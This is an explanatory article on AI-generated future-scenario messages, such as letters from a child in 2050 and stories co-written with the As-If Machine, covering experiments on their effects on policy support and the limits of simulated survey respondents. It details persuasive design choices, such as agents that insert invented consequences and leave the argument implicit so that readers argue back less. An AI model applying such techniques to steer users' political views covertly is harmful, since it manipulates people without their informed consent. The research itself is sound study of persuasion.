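# AI-generated messages about the future: their effects on policy attitudes and the ethics of shaping public opinion with language models

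## What is an AI-generated future-scenario message?

A future-scenario message is a text, image or video that depicts what life would be like if a government adopted, rejected or neglected a policy. It is AI-generated if an artificial intelligence system produces all or part of it. In one example, a father in the United States reads a letter written in 2050 by his child Pat, who is then 35 and lives in Boston. Pat charges an electric car from the building's solar panels and writes that the income tax rise that worried everyone "turned out to be such a small price to pay". Pat's wedding took place under trees that had not yet been planted when the father read the letter. A companion letter describes 2050 if the public rejects the same policies, with smog at the window, power failures in the heat, and a wedding moved indoors because of air quality alerts. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues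 (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, had the language model GPT-4 write such letters for American parents, using the name, age, gender and location of each parent's child.

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole passages by repeating that prediction, and further training makes it follow instructions, such as a request for a letter from a named child in a named city. It can write a different message for every reader at very little cost, whereas virtual reality and guided letter-writing require equipment or staff.

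### The parts of a message

An AI-generated future-scenario message has four parts: a policy choice, a causal claim that links the choice to an outcome, a depicted consequence, and a speaker who lives with it. The speaker can be a stranger, a relative, or the person using the system. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets people write stories about their own lives in a future shaped by a policy, while a language model offers short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

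| Part | Letter from a future child (Powdthavee and colleagues) | Story about medical care (Ashkinaze and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy choice | A climate package that includes taxes on coal and oil, clean-energy subsidies and higher income tax | Cuts to federal grants that train medical specialists |
| Causal claim | The package makes clean energy cheap and helps stabilise temperatures | Fewer training grants lead to longer waits for specialists |
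| Depicted consequence | A wedding under new trees, or indoors because of bad air | A specialist appointment 14 months away |
| Speaker | The reader's child in 2050 | The participant, in the first person |

Readers can accept one part of a message and reject another. Some people who wrote about delayed care agreed that waits for specialists can be long but did not believe science funding was the cause. In a companion study on a cyberattack against satellites, about one in six substantive complaints was that the story showed personal disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. Readers may learn very little about the policy from a message with that gap, even if it is vivid.

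The four parts also distinguish these messages from similar forms. A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome. Pat's letters draw on projections from a climate simulator, but they give no probabilities, and they report as settled history events that no simulator could supply, such as "the great fires of 2039". An argument states reasons, which a reader can inspect one at a time. A deepfake of a past event is a synthetic recording that passes for a real one, and a viewer can in principle check it against what happened. A scene set in 2050 can't be checked this way, even when a campaign uses the same tools to make it for a video. Whether the scene is manipulative depends on other things, such as what it implies about likelihood. Fiction can be just as personal and vivid without being tied to a policy. For example, Ashkinaze and colleagues had a comparison group use their system to write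 about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours.

Future-scenario messages are harder to distinguish from plain factual description. The comparison group in the letters experiment read a "Status Report from 2050", a bulleted list of much the same consequences in neutral language. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, give characters, events over time, and cause and effect as the three key elements of a narrative. The status report describes consequences but has no characters. Comparing it with Pat's letter therefore tests what a speaker and a story add to a description of 2050, but not the effect of the description itself.

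### Transportation

Narrative persuasion means changing beliefs or attitudes through a story rather than an explicit argument. The best-known account explains it by transportation, or immersion in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described transportation as a melding of attention, imagery and feelings, and measured it with 15 statements that readers rate on a seven-point scale, such as "The narrative affected me emotionally." They predicted that immersed readers' beliefs would move closer to those the story implies, because these readers would argue back less, feel more as if they had lived through the events, and grow attached to the characters.

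In three of Green and Brock's experiments, students read a true story about a small girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. The more immersed readers thought such violence was more common. When one group was asked to circle anything in the story that seemed false, the more immersed half made about 4 circles on average, and the rest made between 10 and 11. These correlations cannot show that immersion caused the differences. So in a fourth experiment, with a story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice, some students read as they would for pleasure while others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grader. Those looking for hard words reported less immersion and agreed less with the story's implied beliefs about loyalty and friendship, at 4.65 versus 4.86 on a seven-point scale. This difference was small, and it lost statistical significance under one of two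 checks for how well the students had understood the story.

Labelling a story as fact or fiction made almost no difference in any of the four experiments, so a story can affect what people believe about the real world even when they know it is invented. The same may be true of letters from 2050, which nobody can take for a factual record.

Later work has qualified the idea that readers leave the real world behind. Green and Appel describe how attention rises and falls during a story and how readers bring in their own memories. Memories that agree with the story strengthen it, while a reader whose experience contradicts it may become critical and stop being absorbed in it. Personalisation, which means building a message from facts about its recipient, in effect relies on the story agreeing with the reader's life.

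### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how remote the event in a story feels, as distinct from transportation, which is the reader's absorption in the story. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) measured remoteness from the self in the here and now along the dimensions of time, space, social connection and hypotheticality (how unreal or unlikely something seems). They argue that people think about remote things more abstractly. For example, people might think of a friend's wedding next year as a celebration of love, but think about what to wear if the wedding is tomorrow. Pat's letter keeps the date at 2050 but puts the reader's own child there, which ought to reduce social distance the most.

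Ledgerwood and Trope (2010), in *Attitudes as global and local action guides*, distinguished global evaluations, which sum up a person's view across situations, from local ones, which depend on the particular case. They proposed that distance helps determine which kind guides a response. On that account, readers judge a faraway climate policy by their general principles and a nearby one by its concrete details. Those details include a higher tax bill as well as cleaner air, so closeness alone does not determine whether support rises or falls.

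Climate campaigners have tended to work from a simpler prediction, that distance weakens concern, so reducing it will lead people to act. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025), a paper on hikers affected by wildfires, reviews that idea and reports little evidence that reducing distance works on its own.

The theory assumes that distance makes thinking more abstract, and the evidence for this has weakened too. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 11,775 people, collected through 78 laboratories. Participants chose between describing everyday actions by their purpose (abstract) and by the steps involved (concrete). Distance in time and distance in space had effects less than a tenth as large as those in the original studies, and likelihood had almost no effect. Social distance appeared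 to make thinking more concrete, until the team corrected for differences in how positive the abstract and concrete answers sounded.

These tests weaken the explanation, but they did not cover attitudes, and a risk can feel close to someone whether or not their thinking becomes less abstract. Ashkinaze and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by asking about closeness directly, such as whether people can clearly imagine funding cuts affecting them personally, and by measuring policy attitudes with separate questions.

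### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose people who have read a letter from 2050 support climate policy more than people who have not. The letter may have persuaded them, or people who already cared about the climate may have chosen to read it. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the messages at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. If a later gap is too large to be due to chance, researchers can attribute it to the message.

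The meaning of the gap depends on the control group, the people who get something else or nothing. Ashkinaze and colleagues used two controls in each study. Some participants read a vignette, a short fixed story that experts had written on the same broad topic, and others used the writing system for the unrelated fantasies about celebrities and colours. Co-writing a personal story made science funding feel closer by 0.80 standard deviations (SDs, a unit of spread) compared with the unrelated writing, but by only 0.36 compared with the vignette. Neither figure is the one true effect, because the larger includes everything that a story on the topic does and the smaller is the difference from one particular story.

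Researchers can also fool themselves when they measure a dozen outcomes and can choose among several defensible rules for excluding careless participants, because some combination will often show an effect by chance. Preregistration limits this by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analyses before they analyse the data. Powdthavee and colleagues named two primary outcomes in advance, support for the whole climate package and a donation to charity. Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan, but readers can see where they did. Ashkinaze and colleagues, for example, disclose that they skipped a planned review of participants' own descriptions of technical faults.

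Most studies record a policy attitude, meaning how far a person supports or opposes a policy, on a rating scale. One study may use seven points from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" and another a slider from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the SD, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average:

effect in SDs = (average in the message group − average in the control group) ÷ SD

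Ashkinaze and colleagues found effects of 0.16 standard deviations (SD) on attitudes to science funding and 0.54 SD on attitudes to satellite cybersecurity, both compared with the vignette. On a 100-point scale where answers have an SD of 25, these effects would equal 4 and 13.5 points. An SD of 25 is realistic, since the SDs on their satellite sliders ranged from about 16 to 30, but their headline figures combine several questions and so don't convert exactly into points on any one scale.

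If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the message group would be more supportive than about 56% of the control group at an effect of 0.16 SD, and more supportive than about 71% at 0.54 SD. The original experiment on distance in time reported an effect of 0.92 SD, while Calderon and colleagues found 0.08 SD.

An effect's size in SDs depends on how much people's opinions vary. A four-point effect is 0.25 SD where people largely agree and the SD is 16, but only 0.13 SD where they are divided and the SD is 30. Estimates also have a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the science-funding estimate of 0.16, the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.32, or from no effect to twice the estimate.

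### Beliefs, emotions, policy support and behaviour

A claim that a message "works" means little unless it specifies whether the message changed beliefs, emotions, policy support or behaviour. A belief is what a reader thinks is true or likely, such as the chance that the better 2050 happens. Emotions include fear, hope and empathy with the people living then. Policy support is a judgement about what a government should do. A reader can be moved by Pat's ruined wedding and still think the tax is too high. Behaviour is what people do, preferably when it requires them to give something up. Powdthavee and colleagues measured all four outcomes. To measure behaviour, they gave each parent a 50-cent bonus to keep or donate to a reforestation charity.

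Stated intentions are hard to classify as either support or behaviour. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants whether they would vote against a candidate who cut funding for satellite security, and counted the answers as part of the policy attitude. That seems right, since participants did not actually have to vote.

In practice, interventions can affect these outcomes differently. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened beliefs about climate change the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation, the reverse of receiving one from Pat, increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. Stirring up negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%. The only outcome that took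 real effort was a task participants completed to have trees planted, and none of the 11 interventions led them to do more of it.

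## How does a language model produce one?

A researcher or campaigner chooses a future scenario and a source for it, writes instructions for a language model (the prompt), and adds facts about the reader. The model generates the message, a person may check it, and a survey or website delivers it. Each claim in the message comes from the source, the author of the prompt, the facts about the reader, or the model. The text reads equally smoothly in every case, so judging a message requires tracing each claim to its origin.

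### From a climate simulator to a letter

Powdthavee and colleagues started with En-ROADS, a computer simulator that projects how climate policies would affect energy use and temperatures. They chose two pathways to 2050: "Sustainability", with strong climate policies, and "Middle of the Road", with limited action. GPT-4 turned each pathway into two letters, one from an unnamed person living in 2050 and one from the reader's own child. For the child's letters, parents entered the child's details and picked a picture to represent the child. The child's age determines how old the writer is in 2050, so Pat, who is 35 in 2050, would be ten in 2025.

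These facts changed very little of the text. In the sample letters, the stranger's version and Pat's match almost sentence for sentence. "Dear Reader" becomes "Dear dad", Boston is added, and a community gathering under new trees becomes Pat's wedding. Both writers describe hiking last weekend in a former dustbowl full of butterflies. Pat describes rising seas as a problem for "the coastal cities" without mentioning that Boston is one. Comparing the two letters therefore tests the effect of adding a family relationship and a wedding, rather than the effect of fitting the forecast to the family's circumstances.

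Delivery also affects what people take in. In an online survey, parents could open two letters, one describing a good 2050 and the other a bad one, in either order. Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, only 1,654 (68%) opened both. The design relies on the contrast between the two futures, which parents who open only one letter don't see.

### The As-If Machine

People receive the letters already written, whereas the As-If Machine helps users write their own story. Ashkinaze and colleagues split this help among four "agents", each a separate request to a language model with its own instructions. Before the agents run, the participant answers intake questions, and the system joins the answers into a short profile.

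Suppose a commuter called Dana takes part in the satellite study. The intake form asks participants where they live, which everyday service they rely on most, how much cash they would have if card payments failed, and whom they would most want to reach and why. Dana lives in a suburb in Ohio, relies most on a maps app, has almost no cash, and would want to reach a child to arrange the school pick-up.

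| Agent | Works from | Produces | Dana's story (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initializer | The profile and the researchers' scenario | An opening, which the participant sees | The map freezes as Dana drives home from work |
| Predictor | The profile and the scenario | Likely consequences for this person | Card readers fail, Dana has eight dollars, and calls to the child don't connect |
| Storyteller | The opening and the consequences | A plot of about 100 words | Dana finds the way home from memory, rations cash for days, and still can't arrange the pick-up |
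| Autocompleter | The profile, the event, the plot and the text so far | Short continuations while the participant types | After "I pulled into the gas station and", it offers "the card reader on the pump was blank" |

Dana sees the opening at the top of the page but not the plot, which is given only to the Autocompleter to guide its suggestions. Dana can take the story in another direction, but the suggestions will keep leading back to the plot.

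The Autocompleter makes its first suggestion once the participant has written at least one sentence and then paused for 0.3 seconds in the middle of another. Each suggestion is 10 to 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The participant presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it. Nobody else can check a suggestion before it appears, so the participant has to check it.

In early trials, a user would type "I was..." and the program would finish the sentence with an emotion the user didn't feel. Users often objected, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed the Autocompleter to continue the events without describing what the writer thinks or feels. It may write that the pump's card reader is blank, but not that Dana is terrified. They also banned metaphors and sentimentality, and kept the policy argument out of the text. Leaving out the argument is partly a persuasive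 technique. They explain in their design notes that people argue back less when they infer a point from events than when someone states it.

### Who supplied the detail and who supplied the emotion

Across both studies, participants received 23,496 suggestions and accepted 4,068, about one in six. To compare the model's writing with the participants', Ashkinaze and colleagues gathered each participant's accepted suggestions into one text and treated the rest of the story as the participant's own. This produced 285 pairs of texts on science funding and 259 on satellites. They compared the two texts in each pair on 109 features, including types of grammar and categories of words, such as words for nervousness.

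The accepted suggestions described the setting and physical details, while the participants' own text expressed the emotion. The suggestions had more nouns, longer words and more "-ing" clauses. Their most distinctive words included "fellows" and "NIH" (the US National Institutes of Health) in the science funding study, and "street" and "kitchen" in the satellite study. Participants used "I" and "my" far more often, along with words such as "feel", "wonder", "worried" and "panic". Given one text of each kind, a simple statistical classifier would correctly identify which was which about 91% of the time for science funding and 94% for satellites.

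The pattern held across two quite different topics, with 83 of the 109 differences running in the same direction. The researchers had told the Autocompleter to leave emotion out, so the pattern shows that the instruction worked, not that people and language models naturally divide the work this way. The analysis covers only the suggestions that people kept, and its split between human and AI text is approximate because participants could edit a suggestion after accepting it.

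### Where invention enters

The details in Dana's story come from three sources. Dana supplied the suburb, the maps app and the school pick-up. The researchers decided that attackers break in through a weakness in remote-access software, that repairs take days, and that the story ends with "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot". The model made up the eight dollars and the blank card reader.

The researchers often devised the causal link between policy and outcome themselves. For the story about medical care, they told the agents to have a hospital scheduler explain that a lost federal grant had cut the number of trainee specialists from 20 a year to 12, and that waiting times had tripled as a result. Longer waits are plausible, but a tripling is doubtful, because most of the specialists who see patients in a given year finished training long before, so a smaller class would lengthen waits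 gradually. The satellite scenario has firmer support. Its consequences draw on a published analysis of a world without satellite data, and banks and power grids do use satellite timing signals.

Researchers can also set the magnitudes. The 14-month wait was the same whether a participant's greatest health concern was cancer or dental health, and some readers found that wait implausible. In the letters, the bad future comes from the "Middle of the Road" pathway, which isn't the worst one, yet Pat writes that temperatures "have far exceeded our worst projections". The neutral status report that the comparison group read makes almost the same claim, so checking the letter against it wouldn't expose the problem.

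The model has the most freedom with personal details. Two people in the satellite study reported suggestions that were untrue of their lives, including a phone call to an aunt who had died. Such mistakes can be upsetting, but participants spot them at once and can reject them. Few participants could judge a policy claim, such as whether losing a training grant triples waiting times. Readers are therefore best at catching the inventions that matter least to the policy question, so someone who knows the policy has to check the rest before the message goes out.

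### Using scenarios to evaluate a policy

The same technique can help people examine a policy instead of promoting it. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) studied Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to label certain AI-generated content. The researchers had GPT-4 write a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, in which AI harms the news. GPT-4 then rewrote the story as if Article 50 were law. The prompts prohibited analysis and solutions, and the rewrite prompt also prohibited comment on whether the law worked.

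The researchers first asked GPT-4 for ten stories on each of ten broad themes, such as autonomy and well-being. The stories repeated a few harms. All ten about autonomy involved machines acting on their own, and nine of the ten about well-being involved mental harm, while none involved physical harm. When the prompt leaves the choice of scenario to the model, the result may therefore be the most familiar future rather than the most likely or important one.

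Barnett and colleagues supplied GPT-4 with 50 specific harms from an existing list, which researchers had compiled from stories written by people. GPT-4 wrote three pairs of stories for each harm, and two of the authors checked whether all 150 pairs depicted the harm requested. The stories for 11 harms failed this check. Requests for physical harm produced stories about anxiety and paranoia, and GPT-4 produced no usable story about discrimination. This left 117 pairs on 39 harms.

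Next, 234 people in the United States rated the stories from 1 to 5. Each person read three pairs, and half the raters of each pair saw the rewritten version first. Average severity fell from 3.66 without the law to 3.27 with it, and so did the estimated number of people affected. Plausibility stayed at about 3.9. Severity fell significantly for harms to jobs and politics, among others, but not for harms to education, security or social cohesion. It rose slightly for "media fatigue", perhaps because labels give people one more thing to process. So the method can produce results that count against a policy, which a persuasive letter isn't designed to do.

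However, the raters judged GPT-4's account of the law, not the law itself. In one pair of stories, a reader called Mary is stuck in a partisan echo chamber. After the law passes, labels prompt her to question what she reads and look for articles by human authors, and the average severity rating falls by two points. A policymaker would need to know whether labels have that effect on real readers, but GPT-4's story includes the effect without evidence for it. In another story, a journalist trusts news labelled "AI-generated" because she knows that humans have reviewed it. That is nearly the reverse of the law, because Article 50 exempts AI-written text from disclosure if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The study also had no comparison story rewritten under an irrelevant law, so part of the drop in severity could come from the rewriting itself.

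Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to brainstorm and to decide which policies to test properly. It seems useful for that, provided someone who knows the law reads the stories first.

### Testing messages on simulated audiences

Powdthavee and colleagues recommend testing AI-generated messages in advance for signs of exaggeration or implausibility. Testing on people takes time and money, so some researchers use simulated audiences. They give a language model a profile of a person, add the message, and ask the model to answer survey questions as that person would. They repeat this for thousands of profiles and average the answers.

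Survey designers have begun to use simulated respondents for more modest purposes. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, used models to predict the answers of 189 people from demographic facts alone. The study used these predictions to look for faults in the questionnaire and kept them out of the final data. A large language model's (LLM's) training data may already contain the real answers to a survey. To avoid this problem, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them.

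Both projects concern how people answer a question, but a campaigner testing a letter from 2050 wants to know how much the letter would change the answers, which is called the treatment effect. A simulation can get the answers nearly right and the effect wrong. Suppose that real support for a policy averages 70 out of 100 without a message and 72 with it. A simulation that gives 71 in both cases is only one point off each time, but it misses the effect entirely. If it gives 60 and 62 instead, each answer is ten points off, but the effect is exactly right because the errors cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

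*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using data on 59,508 people from the international test of 11 climate interventions described earlier. Li and Ji use "statistical realism" to mean how closely simulated answers resemble real ones. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were given a profile of each person, with details such as age, education, political views and household appliances, and predicted that person's climate beliefs, policy support and performance on the tree-planting task.

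Simulated individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on average, close to the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the error of the regressions. These estimates were hardly more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (the correlation was 0.10).

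The prompt that produced the most realistic answers showed the model how six similar people had answered, and it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku on the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8 points to 44. A prompt that had the model first reason through a person's values and beliefs reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher selecting for realism would not have chosen it.

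Part of the problem is that belief and action were much more closely linked in the models' simulated data than in real participants. The correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the tree-planting task was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the prompt. Li and Ji also reversed the persuasive content of three of the interventions. Predicted attitudes generally shifted to match, but predicted action showed no consistent pattern.

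Letters from the future may be especially hard to test this way. Li and Ji found that the models did better on messages about social norms than on exercises that ask people to imagine a situation. They suggest that people bring experiences to such exercises that the text doesn't contain. Simulated answers also tend to vary too little, according to the review *Beyond Static Responses* (2025). This makes the same change in points look larger when expressed in standard deviations.

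Larger or newer models may predict effects better, and Li and Ji's evidence covers only climate topics. But realistic answers alone wouldn't show that a newer model predicts effects accurately. Li and Ji recommend using simulations to choose which messages to test on people, and checking the predicted effects against a real experiment, or at least a small pilot, before relying on them.

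## Do these messages change support for policies?

Three randomised experiments have tested AI-generated stories about policy futures on real readers, with mixed results. Parents who read letters from 2050 did not support climate policy more than parents who read about the same futures as plain facts. People who co-wrote a story with AI about delayed medical care were slightly more supportive of science funding, but that gain may be due to chance. Co-writing a story about a satellite attack greatly increased support for satellite security. Experiments with images, and with stories that people wrote themselves, help show how much the effect depends on the policy and on what the comparison group saw.

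### Letters compared with a factual report

Powdthavee and colleagues recruited 3,000 American parents of children aged 15 or under through Prolific, an online panel that pays study participants. They randomly assigned each parent to the status report, the stranger's letters or the child's letters, all of which covered both the good and the bad 2050. Parents then answered questions about the two futures, rated the climate package from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"), and decided what to do with their 50-cent bonus.

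Neither kind of letter had a detectable effect on policy support or donations. Compared with the report, average support was 0.01 points lower after the stranger's letters (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18) and 0.05 points lower after the child's (−0.25 to 0.14). The standard deviation of answers was 1.66 points, so the data are compatible with a gain of at most about 0.11 standard deviations. The share of parents who donated was 46% after the report, 50% after the stranger's letters and 51% after the child's. These differences could also be due to chance, since the intervals run from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 9 or 10.

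Signing the letters as the reader's own child made no detectable difference to either outcome. This is evidence that such light personalisation does not make these messages more persuasive, but it does not rule out an effect from more extensive personalisation.

Support for the whole package averaged 5.78 out of 7 among report readers, which may have left little room for it to rise. But parents also rated the package's eight parts separately, and neither letter group differed significantly from report readers on any of them, even though some had plenty of room. Support for a higher income tax, for example, averaged 4.14 among report readers and 4.27 and 4.30 in the letter groups.

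Because the status report described the same futures, this result means only that adding a speaker and a story to the facts had no detectable effect. Reading about 2050 in any form may still have changed some minds. All three groups said they would accept an average income tax rate of about 20%, after the survey told them that the current rate was 15%. The study had no group without a reading, so we can't tell whether the report and the letters both raised that figure or parents would have given it anyway.

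### The parents left out of the analysis

Another weakness of the comparison is that Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the parents who had opened both texts. These were 1,654 of the 2,422 who passed the quality checks: 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group.

The paper does not report how many parents were assigned to each group. If the groups were equal, as planned, each had about 807 parents at that point, and roughly 82% of the report group stayed in the analysis, compared with 64% of the stranger group and 59% of the child group. Final groups this uneven would almost never occur by chance if the message had no influence on who opened both texts. The letters are about three times as long as the reports, which may be why more of the people who received letters stopped after one.

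If one message causes more people to drop out than another, random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are alike, and a difference between them may reflect who stayed rather than what they read. Suppose the letters had no effect on anyone's views, and parents who skipped a text were one point less supportive of climate policy than parents who opened both. Dropping 18% of the report group would raise its average by 0.18 points, and dropping 41% of the child group would raise its average by 0.41. The child's letters would then appear to increase support by over 0.2 points more than the report. If the parents who skipped a text were instead more supportive than the rest, dropping them would hide a real gain. Either error would be larger than the effects the study reports.

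Powdthavee and colleagues planned this exclusion before they saw the data, so they could not have chosen it to fit the results, but planning it does not remove the bias. The remaining groups look similar on the traits that the survey measured, which is more reassuring. Their politics, income and education differ no more than would be expected by chance, though parents in the stranger group were about a year older. Adjusting for such traits left the results almost unchanged. The groups could still differ in traits that the survey did not measure, such as patience or interest in the climate.

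The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in their assigned groups, whether or not they read the message. It also estimates the effect of sending a message, which is useful to campaigners because they can send a letter but can't make people finish it. The paper's appendix does not include this analysis. Its robustness checks adjust for background traits but cover only the same 1,654 parents, not all 2,422. The raw data are public, so other researchers could run the analysis if the file includes answers from the missing 768. Until then, a fair summary is that the study found no detectable effect among parents who opened both texts.

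### Stories that people write with a language model

In both experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared co-writing a story with the As-If Machine against the two controls, the vignette and the unrelated writing. The unrelated writing controls for the novelty and effort of writing with an AI. All participants answered questions about the policy immediately afterwards.

The first experiment ran in April 2026 with 1,007 Americans. Its vignette, which earlier researchers had used to encourage support for science, was about a girl whose cancer was cured by CAR-T therapy, a treatment that uses re-engineered immune cells. The second experiment ran in August 2026 with 894 people, and its vignette came from a NATO workshop on a day without satellites. The figures below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for attitudes.

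| Outcome | Compared with the vignette | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| Science funding: attitudes | +0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | +0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Satellite cybersecurity: closeness | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Satellite cybersecurity: attitudes | +0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | +0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

The AI-generated messages made both risks feel closer, by almost the same amount in each experiment. Much of this change came from people who would otherwise have felt the issue had very little to do with them. The effects on attitudes were quite different between the experiments.

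For science funding, the evidence of a change in policy support is weaker than the figure of 0.16 suggests. The attitude score combines two questions. One is how much the person has benefited from American science, which is a belief about the past. The other is what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Participants who had written about delayed care answered 19.4% on average, compared with 17.2% after the vignette and 16.8% after unrelated writing. Answers had an SD of more than 20 points, so gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. The question also measures support poorly, because the NIH receives less than 1% of federal spending, and few people who answered near 17% can have known that.

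The satellite results are much stronger. Here the attitude score combines seven sliders from 0 to 100, which cover how important the issue is, how much the government should spend, and whether participants would vote against politicians who cut funding. Scores rose on all three. People who had co-written a story rated the priority of cybersecurity grants to state and local governments at 74 on average, compared with 62 in both comparison groups. Their average for voting against a candidate who cut satellite security was 72, compared with 62 after the vignette and 58 after unrelated writing. On the spending questions alone, which are the closest to policy support in the narrow sense, co-writers scored 0.51 SD higher than the vignette group.

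Some of that gain may come from people giving the answer they think the researchers want. People who have just spent seven minutes describing a day without card payments can guess what the study is about, unlike those who wrote about meeting a celebrity. Vignette readers had a similar hint, so the comparison with them is less vulnerable to this problem than the comparison with unrelated writing. The effect is still large compared with vignette readers, so guessing is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

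These experiments also excluded people after assigning them to groups, including anyone in the two writing groups who reported a serious technical fault. Vignette readers could not be excluded for this reason because they never used the writing system. But the final groups were nearly equal in size (298, 303 and 293 in the satellite study) and did not differ significantly on any measured background trait after correction for multiple comparisons. The problem therefore looks much smaller than in the letters experiment.

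### What the ready-made stories achieved

Subtracting one comparison from the other gives the difference between reading the vignette and writing about something unrelated. The vignette made the issue feel closer by 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44 SD in the science study and by 0.52 SD in the satellite study. A story that was identical for every reader thus produced more than half of the total gain in closeness.

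The same subtraction for attitudes gives −0.06 SD for science funding and +0.12 SD for satellite cybersecurity. With groups this size, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Two expert-written stories made an issue feel about half an SD closer to readers but did not detectably change what they supported.

For science, co-writing shows a larger gain over the vignette than over unrelated writing only because vignette readers ended up slightly less supportive than people who had written about celebrities and colours. That may well be chance. If it is, the comparison with unrelated writing gives the better estimate of what the system adds, which is 0.10 SD, though the true effect may be zero. The vignette differed from the co-written stories in content as well as format. It described a discovery that saved a child, while the participants wrote about funding cuts that delayed their own care.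 A fixed story about a delayed appointment would have been a closer match.

For satellites, support was lowest after unrelated writing, slightly higher after the vignette and far higher after co-writing. The experiment can't identify what the co-written story had that the NATO scenario lacked, because Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the system as a whole, without separate versions that removed the personal details, the opening or the AI's suggestions. Participants also spent several minutes writing, and working out the consequences for themselves may matter more than any sentence the model supplied. A group that wrote about the same attack without AI help would test that.

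### Differences by prior familiarity

Before the task, participants rated their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 7. Ashkinaze and colleagues had predicted larger effects among less familiar participants and had registered two cutoffs for that group. The effects on attitudes for participants under the lower cutoff (a rating of 1 or 2), in standard deviations, were as follows:

| Participants | Compared with the vignette | Compared with unrelated writing |
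|---|---|---|
| Science funding, less familiar (488 people) | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| Science funding, more familiar (519) | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Satellite cybersecurity, less familiar (425) | +0.68 | +0.84 |
| Satellite cybersecurity, more familiar (469) | +0.47 | +0.53 |

All four comparisons were in the predicted direction. On average, the stories did not change the attitudes of people who already knew something about science funding, so the small overall effect came entirely from everyone else.

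The evidence that the messages affect less familiar people more is weaker than the table suggests. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is due to chance. In the satellite study, the formal tests supported a larger effect among less familiar people only in comparisons with unrelated writing. Moving the familiarity cutoff to 3 weakened the pattern in both studies. In an analysis that used the full familiarity scale instead of a cutoff, greater familiarity reliably predicted smaller effects on closeness but not on attitudes. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the effect was so much larger for satellites than for science funding, because people who were more familiar with satellite security still shifted by about half an SD, more than the less familiar group in the science study.

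### Pictures of better and worse cities

Images can show a policy's consequences without a narrator or a personal profile. In *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024) tested how such images affected support for a hypothetical transport bill. MIT Sloan describes the bill as a $500 billion investment in public transport and walkability that would halve car dependency. The researchers deliberately worded it to be ambitious and antagonistic.

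The two experiments included 3,129 Americans. Everyone saw photographs of familiar streets as they are now, such as a motorway in Austin, Texas. They then saw the same streets after the bill in one of three forms: a short written description, a simple cartoon, or a photorealistic image made by altering the photograph with an AI image generator. In the first experiment, average support on a ten-point scale was 5.4 with the descriptions, 6.0 with the cartoons and 6.4 with the AI images. The AI images' advantage was about 0.32 SD over the descriptions but only about 0.13 SD over the cartoons, so a simple drawing was enough for more than half of the gain over text. The second experiment was preregistered, used new images and found the same overall pattern.

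The results by party attracted the most interest, because Republicans usually oppose such bills. In the first experiment, Republicans' support averaged 4.8 with the AI images, 3.7 with text and 3.5 with cartoons. Nearly a third (32.5%) of those who saw the AI images said they would sign a petition for the bill, compared with about 17% in each of the other groups. Even so, the average Republican who saw the images remained on the opposing half of the scale. The images' gain over text was 1.1 points among Republicans, barely larger than the 1.0 for the whole sample. Republicans stood out mainly in their response to the cartoons, which did not raise their support above the level with text.

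These party figures are also uncertain. They come from 257 Republicans split across three groups, and in the second experiment the pattern was similar but not all of the effects were significant. Participants reported their party at the end, after seeing the images, so the treatment could have changed a few of their answers. It is reasonable to read the first experiment as showing support across parties, but confirming this would require a larger sample of Republicans.

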